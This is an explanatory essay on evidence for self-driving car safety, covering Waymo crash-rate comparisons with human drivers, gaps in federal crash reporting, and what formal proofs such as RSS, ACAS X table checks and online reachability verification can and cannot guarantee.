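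Teoh and colleagues judged 80 of the 736 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

That result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes among the 736 would have given a rate of about 7.4 per million, more than 80% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 they were sure about would have given a rate 88% below the human one. Neither comparison is fair, but the range shows why raw counts of robotaxi crashes are misleading.

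Teoh and colleagues checked their classification of crashes against notes of police involvement in the federal data. They found such notes for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest, and concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. But the last group is large, and by these percentages police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, somewhat more than the 159 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's driverless count in the same proportion would lower the reduction from 68% to about 64%, so this uncertainty has little effect on the result.

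The results by city are less uniform.

| Area | Driverless Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure is nearly worthless as evidence because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. Waymo's true crash rate there could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

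For San Francisco's 25 crashes, the 95% interval runs from a 4% to a 58% reduction, so Waymo probably did better than human drivers, but perhaps not by much. Part of the explanation may be that the official human mileage rose from 8.2 billion in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, possibly because of a data error, which lowered the human crash rate. If human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's reduction would have been about 41%.

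### Why the two sets of figures differ

Waymo's headline figure is for injury crashes, while the 68% covers every crash serious enough to report. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. The IIHS study's data end in 2024, while Waymo's figures include all its driving up to June 2026.

Despite this agreement, IIHS and Waymo differ widely on the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco. IIHS used police counts without correcting for unreported crashes, which Waymo does by dividing by 0.68. Applying the same correction to the IIHS rates gives 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco it gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

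Geography probably explains most of that gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within San Francisco during the study. Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, so it is probably closer to the right comparison. But the choice of benchmark for San Francisco has a large effect on the overall result, because the city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts for the whole fleet. Using the wider area's rate for San Francisco would reduce Waymo's overall figure from 82% to about 71%, and leaving the city out would reduce it to 73%.

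The serious-injury result depends less on the San Francisco data. Without that city, Waymo had one serious-injury crash, compared with about 25 expected from the benchmark. That is still a reduction of at least 78% after allowing for chance.

Comparisons of minor crashes also depend on which crashes police record. In June 2025, Waymo removed its comparison for all police-reported crashes from its main page, saying that California's records miss many crashes that only damage property. The results remain in its downloadable files. The IIHS data fit this explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes recorded in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix. If police in San Francisco record a smaller share of minor crashes, the human crash rate there looks lower than it is, and so does Waymo's advantage. For injuries alone, the IIHS figures put Waymo 76% below human drivers in San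 Francisco.

### Does it matter that human drivers cover trillions of miles?

Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, which makes Waymo's total look trivial. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argues that this difference limits direct comparison. As a point about chance, that is mistaken. The uncertainty in a ratio of two crash rates depends on the number of crashes on each side. If the fleet has x crashes and human drivers have y, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

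√(1/x + 1/y)

The IIHS study included 64 Waymo crashes and 900,509 crashes by human drivers. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of their crash rates is √(1/64 + 1/900,509), or about 0.125, which gives a 95% interval for Waymo's rate of 25% to 40% of the human rate. Ten times as many human crashes would barely change that interval, but four times as many Waymo crashes would halve the standard error.

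Waymo makes the same point with a school test. Comparing a class of 20 pupils with 100,000 others instead of 1,000 hardly helps to show whether the class did unusually well, because the class is so small. A small fleet can still be unrepresentative, however, if it drives on easier roads or in easier conditions, and more miles of the same kind do not correct that.

### Roads, drivers and cars in the benchmark

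Both Waymo and IIHS exclude freeways from their comparisons, so their results don't support claims about freeway driving. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyse. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how it handles construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

On ordinary streets, too, Waymo's cars and human drivers crash in different conditions. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although nearly a quarter of the human records lacked a speed limit. Slower traffic makes injuries less likely. Waymo's weighting by location removes only some of this difference, because half a square mile can contain both a fast avenue and quiet side streets. Darkness may bias the comparison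 against Waymo, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit or time of day needed to measure either effect.

The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that no one knows how many miles people drive impaired or sober. Teoh and colleagues think it is equally legitimate to ask how robotaxis compare with a person driving well, but they did not try to answer that question.

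If impaired drivers accounted for 30% of the vehicles in injury crashes and almost none of the miles, removing them would cut the benchmark by about 30%, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. Impaired drivers would have to account for more than four-fifths of crashed vehicles to explain the whole difference. A careful, sober driver is clearly a harder standard than the average driver, but using that standard probably wouldn't eliminate the difference.

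Some critics cited by Infobae believe that Waymo's results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking, because the benchmark includes old cars that lack it. But according to Waymo, this equipment prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. It would therefore prevent about one crash in eight. It also does little to explain the 96% reduction in intersection crashes, which Waymo says current safety equipment is not yet reducing significantly.

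Insurance claims provide a more direct test. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with recent models, which Waymo says were built from 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Newer equipment therefore accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage. The comparison excludes cars built since 2021, and Waymo took part in the research.

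### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt, while a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger is empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crash count, 31 had nobody inside. Crashes involving empty Waymos caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied ones.

Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison of crash severity across all operators. In crashes that met a fixed severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap. The correction is imperfect because occupied cars may take different routes at different times than empty ones.

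Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also points out that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

If the 31 empty cars in the IIHS data had carried people, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, Waymo's injury crashes would have been about 39% more frequent. By this rough estimate, the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. People in other cars still benefit fully when a robotaxi avoids hitting them, but passengers' own risk may fall by less than 81%.

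### Company data and changing software

Waymo's researchers wrote the main papers behind its method. Outside experts reviewed them for journals, but peer reviewers do not verify the company's mileage. IIHS sorted the crashes and built a human benchmark itself, but it also had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and two of the study's three authors had worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies. Still, misreported mileage could account for the whole 68% reduction only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it reported.

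A subtler weakness is that operators write the crash descriptions that others rely on. Jang used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read them. According to the coded points of contact, the driverless car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified the driverless car as the striking one in only seven of these. Jang concluded that the model tended to follow the operators' framing, even when told to go by the contact alone. Descriptions also omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. In 18% of crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description did not mention the deployment and the model classed the crash as one a person would not report.

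Human readers may be less swayed by a company's wording, and the IIHS researchers treated any recorded airbag deployment as reportable. Their finding that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers is less certain, because it rests on two crashes and on the companies' descriptions. Jang's estimate for rear-end crashes used the coded contact points instead of those descriptions and still heavily favoured driverless cars, which makes the general pattern believable.

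Waymo defends pooling crash data from all its software versions by citing studies of emergency braking that pool several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring past benefit, but it does not show that the latest release is as good as the average.

The published figures allow a crude estimate of Waymo's recent injury-crash rate in Phoenix. Through December 2025 the company had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles there, over 68.6 million miles. Through June 2026 the rate was 0.56, over 92.1 million. The difference implies about 12 injury crashes in the 23.5 million miles added during those six months, or 0.51 per million. Twelve crashes are too few to prove that the newer software is better, but there is no sign that it is worse. Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes has also changed little, from 80% in a study of its first 7.1 million miles, according to Jang, to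 82% now.

### Figures outsiders cannot check

Waymo's crash data have gaps, but outsiders can find them because the company publishes its miles. Federal rules do not require any operator to do this. IIHS counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a former competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. In 2023 alone, Cruise had 38 and Waymo had 16. Cruise's cars may have been more dangerous or may have driven more, but IIHS could not tell which because it lacked the mileage to calculate a crash rate. Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 10 reportable crashes in the study, including those during supervised driving. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Zoox either.

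Jang partly avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. For crashes in which a car turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. But a share can fall because other kinds of crash become more common, so these results cannot establish that any company's cars are safe. About 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison were Waymo's, so there is little evidence about other companies.

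Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per crash comes from supervised driving, so it isn't comparable to Waymo's rider-only record. Even as a measure of driver assistance, a company's average can mislead if people use the feature mainly on easy roads. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles on streets, and the software doesn't change either rate. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on freeways but only 40% of their unassisted miles there, they will have 1.3 crashes per million assisted miles and 2.8 per million unassisted miles. The software would appear to prevent more than half of crashes, although the difference comes entirely from where people use it.

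*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* adjusted one manufacturer's quarterly crash rates for road type and driver age. It had to take information about road use from separate research on the same models, because manufacturers generally report crash rates by their own definitions and release little of the underlying data. Without common definitions of a crash and of distance driven, no adjustment can make such rates fully comparable with national statistics.

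Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin falls under the same federal rules as Waymo's, which do not require companies to report mileage. Without a reliable figure for distance driven, a count of the service's crashes could not support the claims of either Tesla or its critics.

Another widely quoted statistic comes from California's testing rules, which had companies report how many miles their test cars drove in autonomous mode and how many disengagements occurred. A disengagement is an occasion when the system gave up control or the human supervisor took over. A company might have fewer disengagements per mile because its software is better, because it tested on easier streets, or because it told its supervisors to wait longer before stepping in. A cautious supervisor who takes over ten times may prevent one crash or none, and the count is the same either way. Disengagements can help engineers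 find faults in their own system if supervisors follow consistent instructions. They are poor evidence for ranking companies, and they measure supervised tests rather than driverless service.

Crash rates leave out some harms even when the mileage is public. A robotaxi that blocks a street without hitting anything adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count. Koopman, cited by Infobae, warns that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams, minor incidents and unusual failures. These omissions don't make Waymo's injury figures wrong, but a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis may also care about the harms left out.

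### What IIHS asked the regulator to change

NHTSA designed its crash-reporting order mainly to find defects, not to compare fleets with human drivers. At first the order covered almost any contact, so many of the reports described minor scrapes. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 reduced the number of minor crashes that companies must report. They still report every crash with an injury, but they report a crash that only damaged property only if the damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or their own car hit something. They no longer report a light knock from another driver. The new rule makes sense for finding faults because it keeps the crashes that an automated car is more likely to have caused. But no database of human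 drivers' crashes uses a threshold that varies in this way, so Waymo dropped its comparison for minor damage. The change also lowers total crash counts even if the cars drive no differently, so totals from before and after it are not directly comparable.

The amendment also removed the field recording whether police were investigating, which Teoh and colleagues had used, with other information, to check their sorting. IIHS (2026) asked for different changes in a letter to NHTSA on 28 April 2026.

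| Requested change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Monthly mileage by location for every fleet | Only Waymo's crash rate can be calculated |
| One current record per crash, with stable identifiers | The IIHS study began with 1,692 records of 977 incidents |
| No fully redacted descriptions, and fewer redactions elsewhere | Readers cannot judge a crash they cannot see described |
| Standard codes for damage and crash type | "Minor damage" may mean a scratch or a broken rear windscreen |
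| The level of automation in use just before impact | Reports cover any crash within 30 seconds of automated driving |
| Separate entries for remote driving and remote advice | The files treat a person steering from afar like one answering a question |
| The injury scale that police use | Federal injury categories may not match police ones |

IIHS also wanted each report to show which part of the order had required it, because one part covered more serious crashes than the other. It argued that companies would have less work if NHTSA asked for full reports only on the kinds of crash that human drivers report to police. A shorter form could cover minor crashes that might still reveal a defect.

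Mileage is the most important item on the list, because even perfect crash records can't give a crash rate without it. Teoh and colleagues also wanted companies to report driverless miles separately from supervised ones. Otherwise, a robotaxi operator could lower its crash rate by including miles that a human helped to drive. Better federal reports would not improve the data on human drivers used for comparison. States record crashes in different ways, and many records lack exact locations.

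## What proofs about vehicle control establish

Engineers can try to prove properties of a car's control rules to learn how it would behave in situations its fleet has never encountered, which even perfect crash reports would not describe. One proof can cover every combination of speed and distance that fits its mathematical model, including untested ones.

### The steps of a proof

An engineer studying a computer that manages the gap to the car in front starts by modelling how the cars' positions and speeds change when they accelerate or brake, and which accelerations the computer may choose. Engineers call this kind of model a hybrid system because it combines the cars' continuous motion with decisions the computer makes at separate moments.

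The engineer then states the property to be proved, for example that the rear car never runs into the front one. Next, the engineer lists the assumptions, such as how hard each car can brake and how long the computer takes to respond. The last step is to prove that no behaviour possible in the model violates the property.

Models of this kind often leave the computer some choice. For example, a model might allow any acceleration when the gap is large and require hard braking when it is small. A proof about such a model covers every controller that stays within those limits, so a company can tune its car for comfort without redoing the proof.

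A car makes thousands of these decisions on a single trip, and engineers cannot prove each one safe separately. They therefore look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every round of decision and motion, and makes a collision impossible while it holds. Once they have proved all three parts, the property follows for a trip of any length.

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) lists theorem proving, reachability analysis and model checking as the common methods for automated vehicles. In theorem proving, a person and a computer program build a logical argument that the model has the desired property, and the program checks each step. Speeds and distances can be left as symbols instead of specific numbers, so the result covers all their values. Finding the invariant, a condition that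 stays true as the modeled system runs, usually takes human insight.

Reachability analysis computes every state a system could be in at each later moment. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second, can speed up or brake at up to 8 m/s², and cannot reverse. After one second it will have travelled between 6 and 14 metres, and after two seconds between about 6 and 36. If another car's planned path stays clear of every position the first car could occupy at each moment, the two cannot collide. Exact sets are often hard to compute, so programs compute slightly larger ones, which can cause false alarms but not missed collisions.

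Model checking treats the system as a set of separate states with permitted steps between them. A program explores the states the system can reach and either confirms that none of them breaks the property being checked or produces a sequence of steps that leads to one that does. Engineers can use that sequence to find the fault.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) designed the rules so that a car following them would never cause a crash. They did not guarantee that the car would never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop another driver from hitting it and could avoid such situations only by staying off the road.

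The rule for following another car starts from a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow for. The rear car goes on accelerating until its computer responds, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The smallest safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car covers while stopping:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration during the response, b is the guaranteed braking of the rear car, and B is the hardest braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

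In this example, one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at its guaranteed minimum of 4 m/s². The front car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25, so the safe gap is 40.4 metres. The other rows below change one number at a time.

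| Situation | Safe gap (metres) |
|---|---|
| As described | 40.4 |
| Rear car can guarantee only 3 m/s² | 58.8 |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 |

The theorem also holds for braking of 3 m/s² instead of 4, but it then requires a longer distance. It no longer covers a car that keeps 40.4 metres on a road where it can brake at only 3 m/s². In the worst case, that car would hit the stationary car ahead at 10.5 metres per second, or about 23 miles per hour.

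The proof that the rule works uses induction. While the gap is larger than the minimum, the rule does not restrict how the rear car drives. When the gap falls to the minimum, the car must respond as described, and the formula ensures that it has room to stop. Once the gap is safe again, or the car has stopped and later moves off safely, the same reasoning applies to the next stretch of driving.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. The rear car cannot know what brakes the car ahead has. Setting B very high would cover almost every vehicle, but in the extreme the rear car would have to treat everything ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set these values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. Regulators would then have to decide how much unusual behaviour a careful car must allow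 for, a question mathematics cannot settle.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) of Carnegie Mellon University redid the argument in a form a computer could check. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Their invariant is that the rear car, braking at its guaranteed rate, would stop behind the point where the front car would stop if it braked at its maximum. As long as this holds, the cars do not collide. They then narrowed the general rule to specific controllers and translated those into Python code by steps that preserve the proof.

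### Checking an aircraft system against a theorem

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing for large aircraft. It advises pilots to change or keep their vertical speed. The advice comes from a huge table of scores. The designers computed these scores from a simplified model of encounters between aircraft, assigning a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to disturbing the pilot.

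In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues considered the table too complex to verify directly, so they built a separate model of two aircraft and worked out from which positions and speeds each piece of advice would be safe. They defined advice as safe if the aircraft would never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

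One model of aircraft collision avoidance assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the pilot who receives an advisory complies within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration, and that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed. Under those assumptions, a proof in KeYmaera X shows that no near collision can happen if every advisory passes the test for its safe region, no matter how many advisories are issued in a row.

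They then ran this test on the table itself, checking its advice for 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They repeated it for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

The first version of the check tested whether an advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it indefinitely. In each of the 16 cases, about 15 billion entries failed even though a different advisory would have passed. That was just under 8% of the 196 billion entries this version covered. Many of these failures were tolerable, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice to avoid alarming pilots unnecessarily and strengthens it later. The complete system resolved many of the encounters that the researchers built from these failures.

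Using a second version that allowed for one later correction, the researchers found between 32 million and 899 million failures, at most 0.14% of the table. These failures deserve more attention because a later advisory may come too late. Some of the advice may still be safe, though, because the researchers proved only that advice passing their test is safe, not that advice failing it is dangerous.

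In one failure from the first check, the pilot's aircraft and another are flying head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The other aircraft is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the pilot's is climbing at 1,980. If neither changes course, the pilot's aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the other. The table's advice is "Do Not Climb", but a pilot who levels off at once will be only about 30 feet below the other aircraft when they pass.

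The second check found a different problem. An aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and another is 1,500 feet away, 300 feet higher and descending at 3,000. The system advises the first pilot to maintain the descent, but even its strongest descent advisory calls for only 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to escape the other aircraft. If the pilot takes five seconds to follow the first advisory and can follow a second only after seven, no correction in either direction is sure to prevent a near collision. An initial advisory to climb, or not to descend, would have left a safe option.

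Jeannin and colleagues describe this comparison as a thorough test of the tables, not a verification. ACAS X interpolates between the table's entries, and they had not checked the interpolated values. They also assumed that the system knew every position and speed exactly. The theorem is about their model, and the tables satisfied its conditions in some places and violated them in others.

Researchers have continued to develop this model. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, recast the problem in a logic for games. The original study had described each safe region in two forms, one suited to the proof and the other to fast checks of the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety theorem over from the first form to the second with little extra effort.

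### Why exhaustive checking needs abstraction

The ACAS X check was feasible because the table describes two aircraft with seven variables. Street traffic has many more. Describe each of ten road users by two position coordinates, a speed and a direction, and allow 100 values for each of these. The number of combinations is

(100⁴)¹⁰ = 10⁸⁰

A computer that checked a trillion traffic states every second would need 10⁶⁸ seconds to check all 10⁸⁰ of them, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. One more road user would multiply the total by 100 million. Engineers call this growth state explosion. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff allow only 20 values per variable but include the lanes and the car's own state, and arrive at 10⁸² states.

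A coarser grid with ten values per variable would still have 10⁴⁰ combinations, and checking them would miss whatever happens between the grid points. Engineers instead use abstraction, which replaces many states with one description that covers them all. Symbols in a theorem stand for many possible speeds and distances, and a reachable set covers all the places another car might be.

RSS uses abstraction by treating other vehicles one at a time. With ten vehicles nearby, the car works out the highest acceleration each would permit and stays within the lowest limit. This turns one enormous problem into ten small ones, but it works only because the designers chose the rules carefully. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of an added rule that a car must speed up when another approaches fast from behind. The car might then have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the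 one in front, and resolving that conflict would mean considering all the vehicles together.

Abstraction also reduces driving performance. The reachable set of the car in the earlier example is 8 metres long after one second, about 30 after two and 60 after three. A planner that had to avoid every place other cars could be ten seconds from now might find no free road. Engineers can shrink the sets by assuming that other people behave sensibly, but then the proof doesn't cover people who behave otherwise.

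### Verifying a car's plan as it drives

A car that can check its plan against the current traffic situation does not need a guarantee for every possible one. Althoff and Dolan (2014) developed a method for this check in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* and demonstrated it in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon. Their guarantee holds for the uncertainties and behaviours included in the model.

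The framework of Pek and colleagues adds an escape route that is always available. If the car's planning software proposes overtaking, the verifier computes every position that surrounding road users could legally reach over the next few seconds. It then searches for an emergency manoeuvre, such as swerving onto the shoulder, that branches off from the planned path and avoids all those positions. It also allows for sensor noise and for the car drifting from its intended path.

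If the verifier finds such a manoeuvre, the car drives the first part of its plan and the process repeats. If it finds none, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre verified a moment earlier. The car therefore always has a verified way out, provided that it had one at the start and the assumptions hold.

The planning software can be anything, even a learned program that nobody knows how to verify, because the car executes only paths that pass the check. Pek and three colleagues developed this idea further in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). Their goal was legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. In tests on urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe paths even when its planner did not take other road users into account, according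 to Inverse's summary. The Technical University of Munich (2020) quotes Althoff as saying that in simulations the verifier prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. These results come from the developers themselves, and simulated road users may behave better than real ones.

Legal safety is a limited guarantee because it assumes that other road users follow traffic rules, and people sometimes break them. When a road user violates one of these assumptions, the framework of Pek and colleagues drops it for that person, so the next plan allows for more misbehaviour from them. But the car may still be relying on an emergency manoeuvre that it verified under the old assumption. If an oncoming driver suddenly crosses into the car's lane, that manoeuvre may no longer be safe.

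Even the limits assumed for lawful behaviour can be too narrow. In their evaluation, Pek and colleagues assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², so a person starting from rest would cover at most 1.2 metres in two seconds. A child running after a ball could go much farther, and the proof would not cover that case.

Recent projects use the same structure for harder problems. *SanDRA* (2025) has a language model propose driving decisions, uses reachability analysis and model checking to rule out those that could be unsafe or break traffic rules, and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) presents a planner that accounts for road users the car cannot see, such as someone behind a parked van. The car follows an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback exists for everything the hidden person might do.

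That guarantee explicitly assumes that the car starts in a safe state with a plan that keeps it safe, and that the computed sets include everything other road users could do. In practice, however, the method uses traffic rules to limit those sets, so they are complete only for people who obey the rules. They may not include the movements of someone who steps out illegally from behind the van.

Aircraft can use a related safeguard called a control barrier function, which measures how close a vehicle is to the edge of its safe states. A controller uses this function to correct any command that would take the vehicle past that edge. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applied the technique to the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

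### Between the model and the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state that a guarantee about a model implies a guarantee about the real system if the assumptions hold for that system and its surroundings. If an assumption fails, the system may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

A review of what researchers assume covered 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime protection of cyber-physical systems, published from 2014 to 2024. It extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and sorted them by type. An assumption could have more than one label.

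| Type of assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| How the model represents the system, and whether it is accurate | 53.8% |
| Outside conditions, such as the environment, people and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical limits, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety guarantees were the most common kind, but they seldom came with stated assumptions about perception. Li and colleagues conclude that papers often leave the connection between safety and perception implicit. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting conditions. The percentages cover only the papers they selected and show how often each kind of assumption appears, not how often it fails in practice. Still, a car that misses a pedestrian is unsafe, and readers of these papers would often have to guess how reliable the sensors need to be.

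Small errors in an unverified part can cause a collision even if the proof is flawless. The car in the earlier example needs a gap of 40.4 metres. If its sensors overestimate the distance by 5 metres, the controller still does exactly what the theorem requires with the figure it receives, but in the worst case the car hits the one in front at about 6 metres per second, or 14 miles per hour. An engineer could add a margin for measurement error, but would first need to know how large the error can get.

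The software that checks the car can have faults too. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes traffic-rule checkers whose logic researchers have proved correct, so that a programming error cannot make them miss a violation, but it says that lighter, unproved versions are standard in practice. Pek and colleagues kept the prototypes of their modules to a few thousand lines of code, partly so that companies could verify them far more easily than a car's whole software.

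A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the rule "never cause a collision", which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require that their rules allow useful driving. The following-distance formula assumes that no car drives backwards, so a driver who reverses quickly into a parking space can hit a car that has kept the required distance. RSS therefore needs a second formula for vehicles moving towards each other. For two cars approaching at 20 metres per second each, with the same response and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² for both, this formula gives a safe distance of 131 metres.

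Some rules are harder to write as distances, such as the RSS principle that right of way is given, not taken, which depends on what drivers owe one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS states its equations of motion precisely but does not formalise its rules in logic, so nobody can formally derive what they imply. The paper proposes adding a logic of obligation and permission. Without such a logic, two rules might conflict in a situation their designers never considered, and a proof about either rule alone would not reveal the conflict.

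### What defenders say proofs add

Supporters of formal methods reply that every method depends on assumptions, and that a proof at least requires engineers to write them down. A reader of the RSS formula can see that the car must brake at 4 m/s² and can test whether it can do so on wet asphalt. A record of crash-free miles also depends on good brakes and suitable roads, but the total does not show how much worse either could get before the record no longer predicted safety.

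Engineers can also turn written assumptions into checks. Strauss and Mitsch derived runtime monitors from their model. A runtime monitor is a simpler component that checks a complex one during operation and can override it. Theirs compare successive measurements with what the model permits. If a car slows less than it should, the monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies. This may happen too late to prevent a crash, because if the ice is first detected during hard braking, the car may already be too close to the one in front.

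Another argument for proof is that software changes make old mileage harder to rely on. Pek and colleagues' verifier stays the same when the planner changes. Zhao and colleagues judge that formal methods save the most effort when engineers re-verify a system, since a small change often needs only a small repair to the proof. But they rate these methods lowest for the realism of their models, below simulation and well below road tests.

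Defenders also argue that proofs find faults that testing misses. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, regard testing and simulation alone as insufficient for certifying autonomous robots. Tests cover only a sample of situations, which may never include a rare but fatal combination. The ACAS X work lends this argument some support, because the safety theorem gave the researchers a precise criterion that they could apply to all 648 billion entries. They passed the resulting cases to the system's designers to use in harder tests.

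The system's developers had already found the "Do Not Climb" fault, the study's most striking example, through simulation and were correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues used their theorem to make the search for faults systematic, but they do not show how many of their other cases ordinary testing would have missed.

Combining the two approaches may be more productive than choosing between them. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) describe an experiment in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of a car. They wrote the scene and the safety requirements in formal languages, and a program searched for variations of the scene in which real self-driving software would break the requirements. More than 1,000 simulated runs produced several dozen violations.

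The researchers then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a robotic dummy, and recorded several unsafe runs and one collision. The car's paths on the track differed significantly from those in simulation, although its behaviour was similar overall. A search like this can find faults in a complete car but cannot prove that there are none. Fremont and colleagues, who advocate formal methods, say that existing verification techniques do not scale to systems with complex learned perception.

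## What can be proved about neural networks and perception

A car's camera system is hard to verify because its neural networks are very large and nobody has stated precisely what they should do. Researchers have made much more progress on handling the networks' size than on writing that specification.

### What a verifier checks

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so people can prove things about it as they can about any other formula. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a limit on the output, and tries to prove that the output stays within the limit for every input in the region. A region usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so the verifier analyzes them together. It may find a proof or a counterexample (an input whose output exceeds the limit), or it may run out of time.

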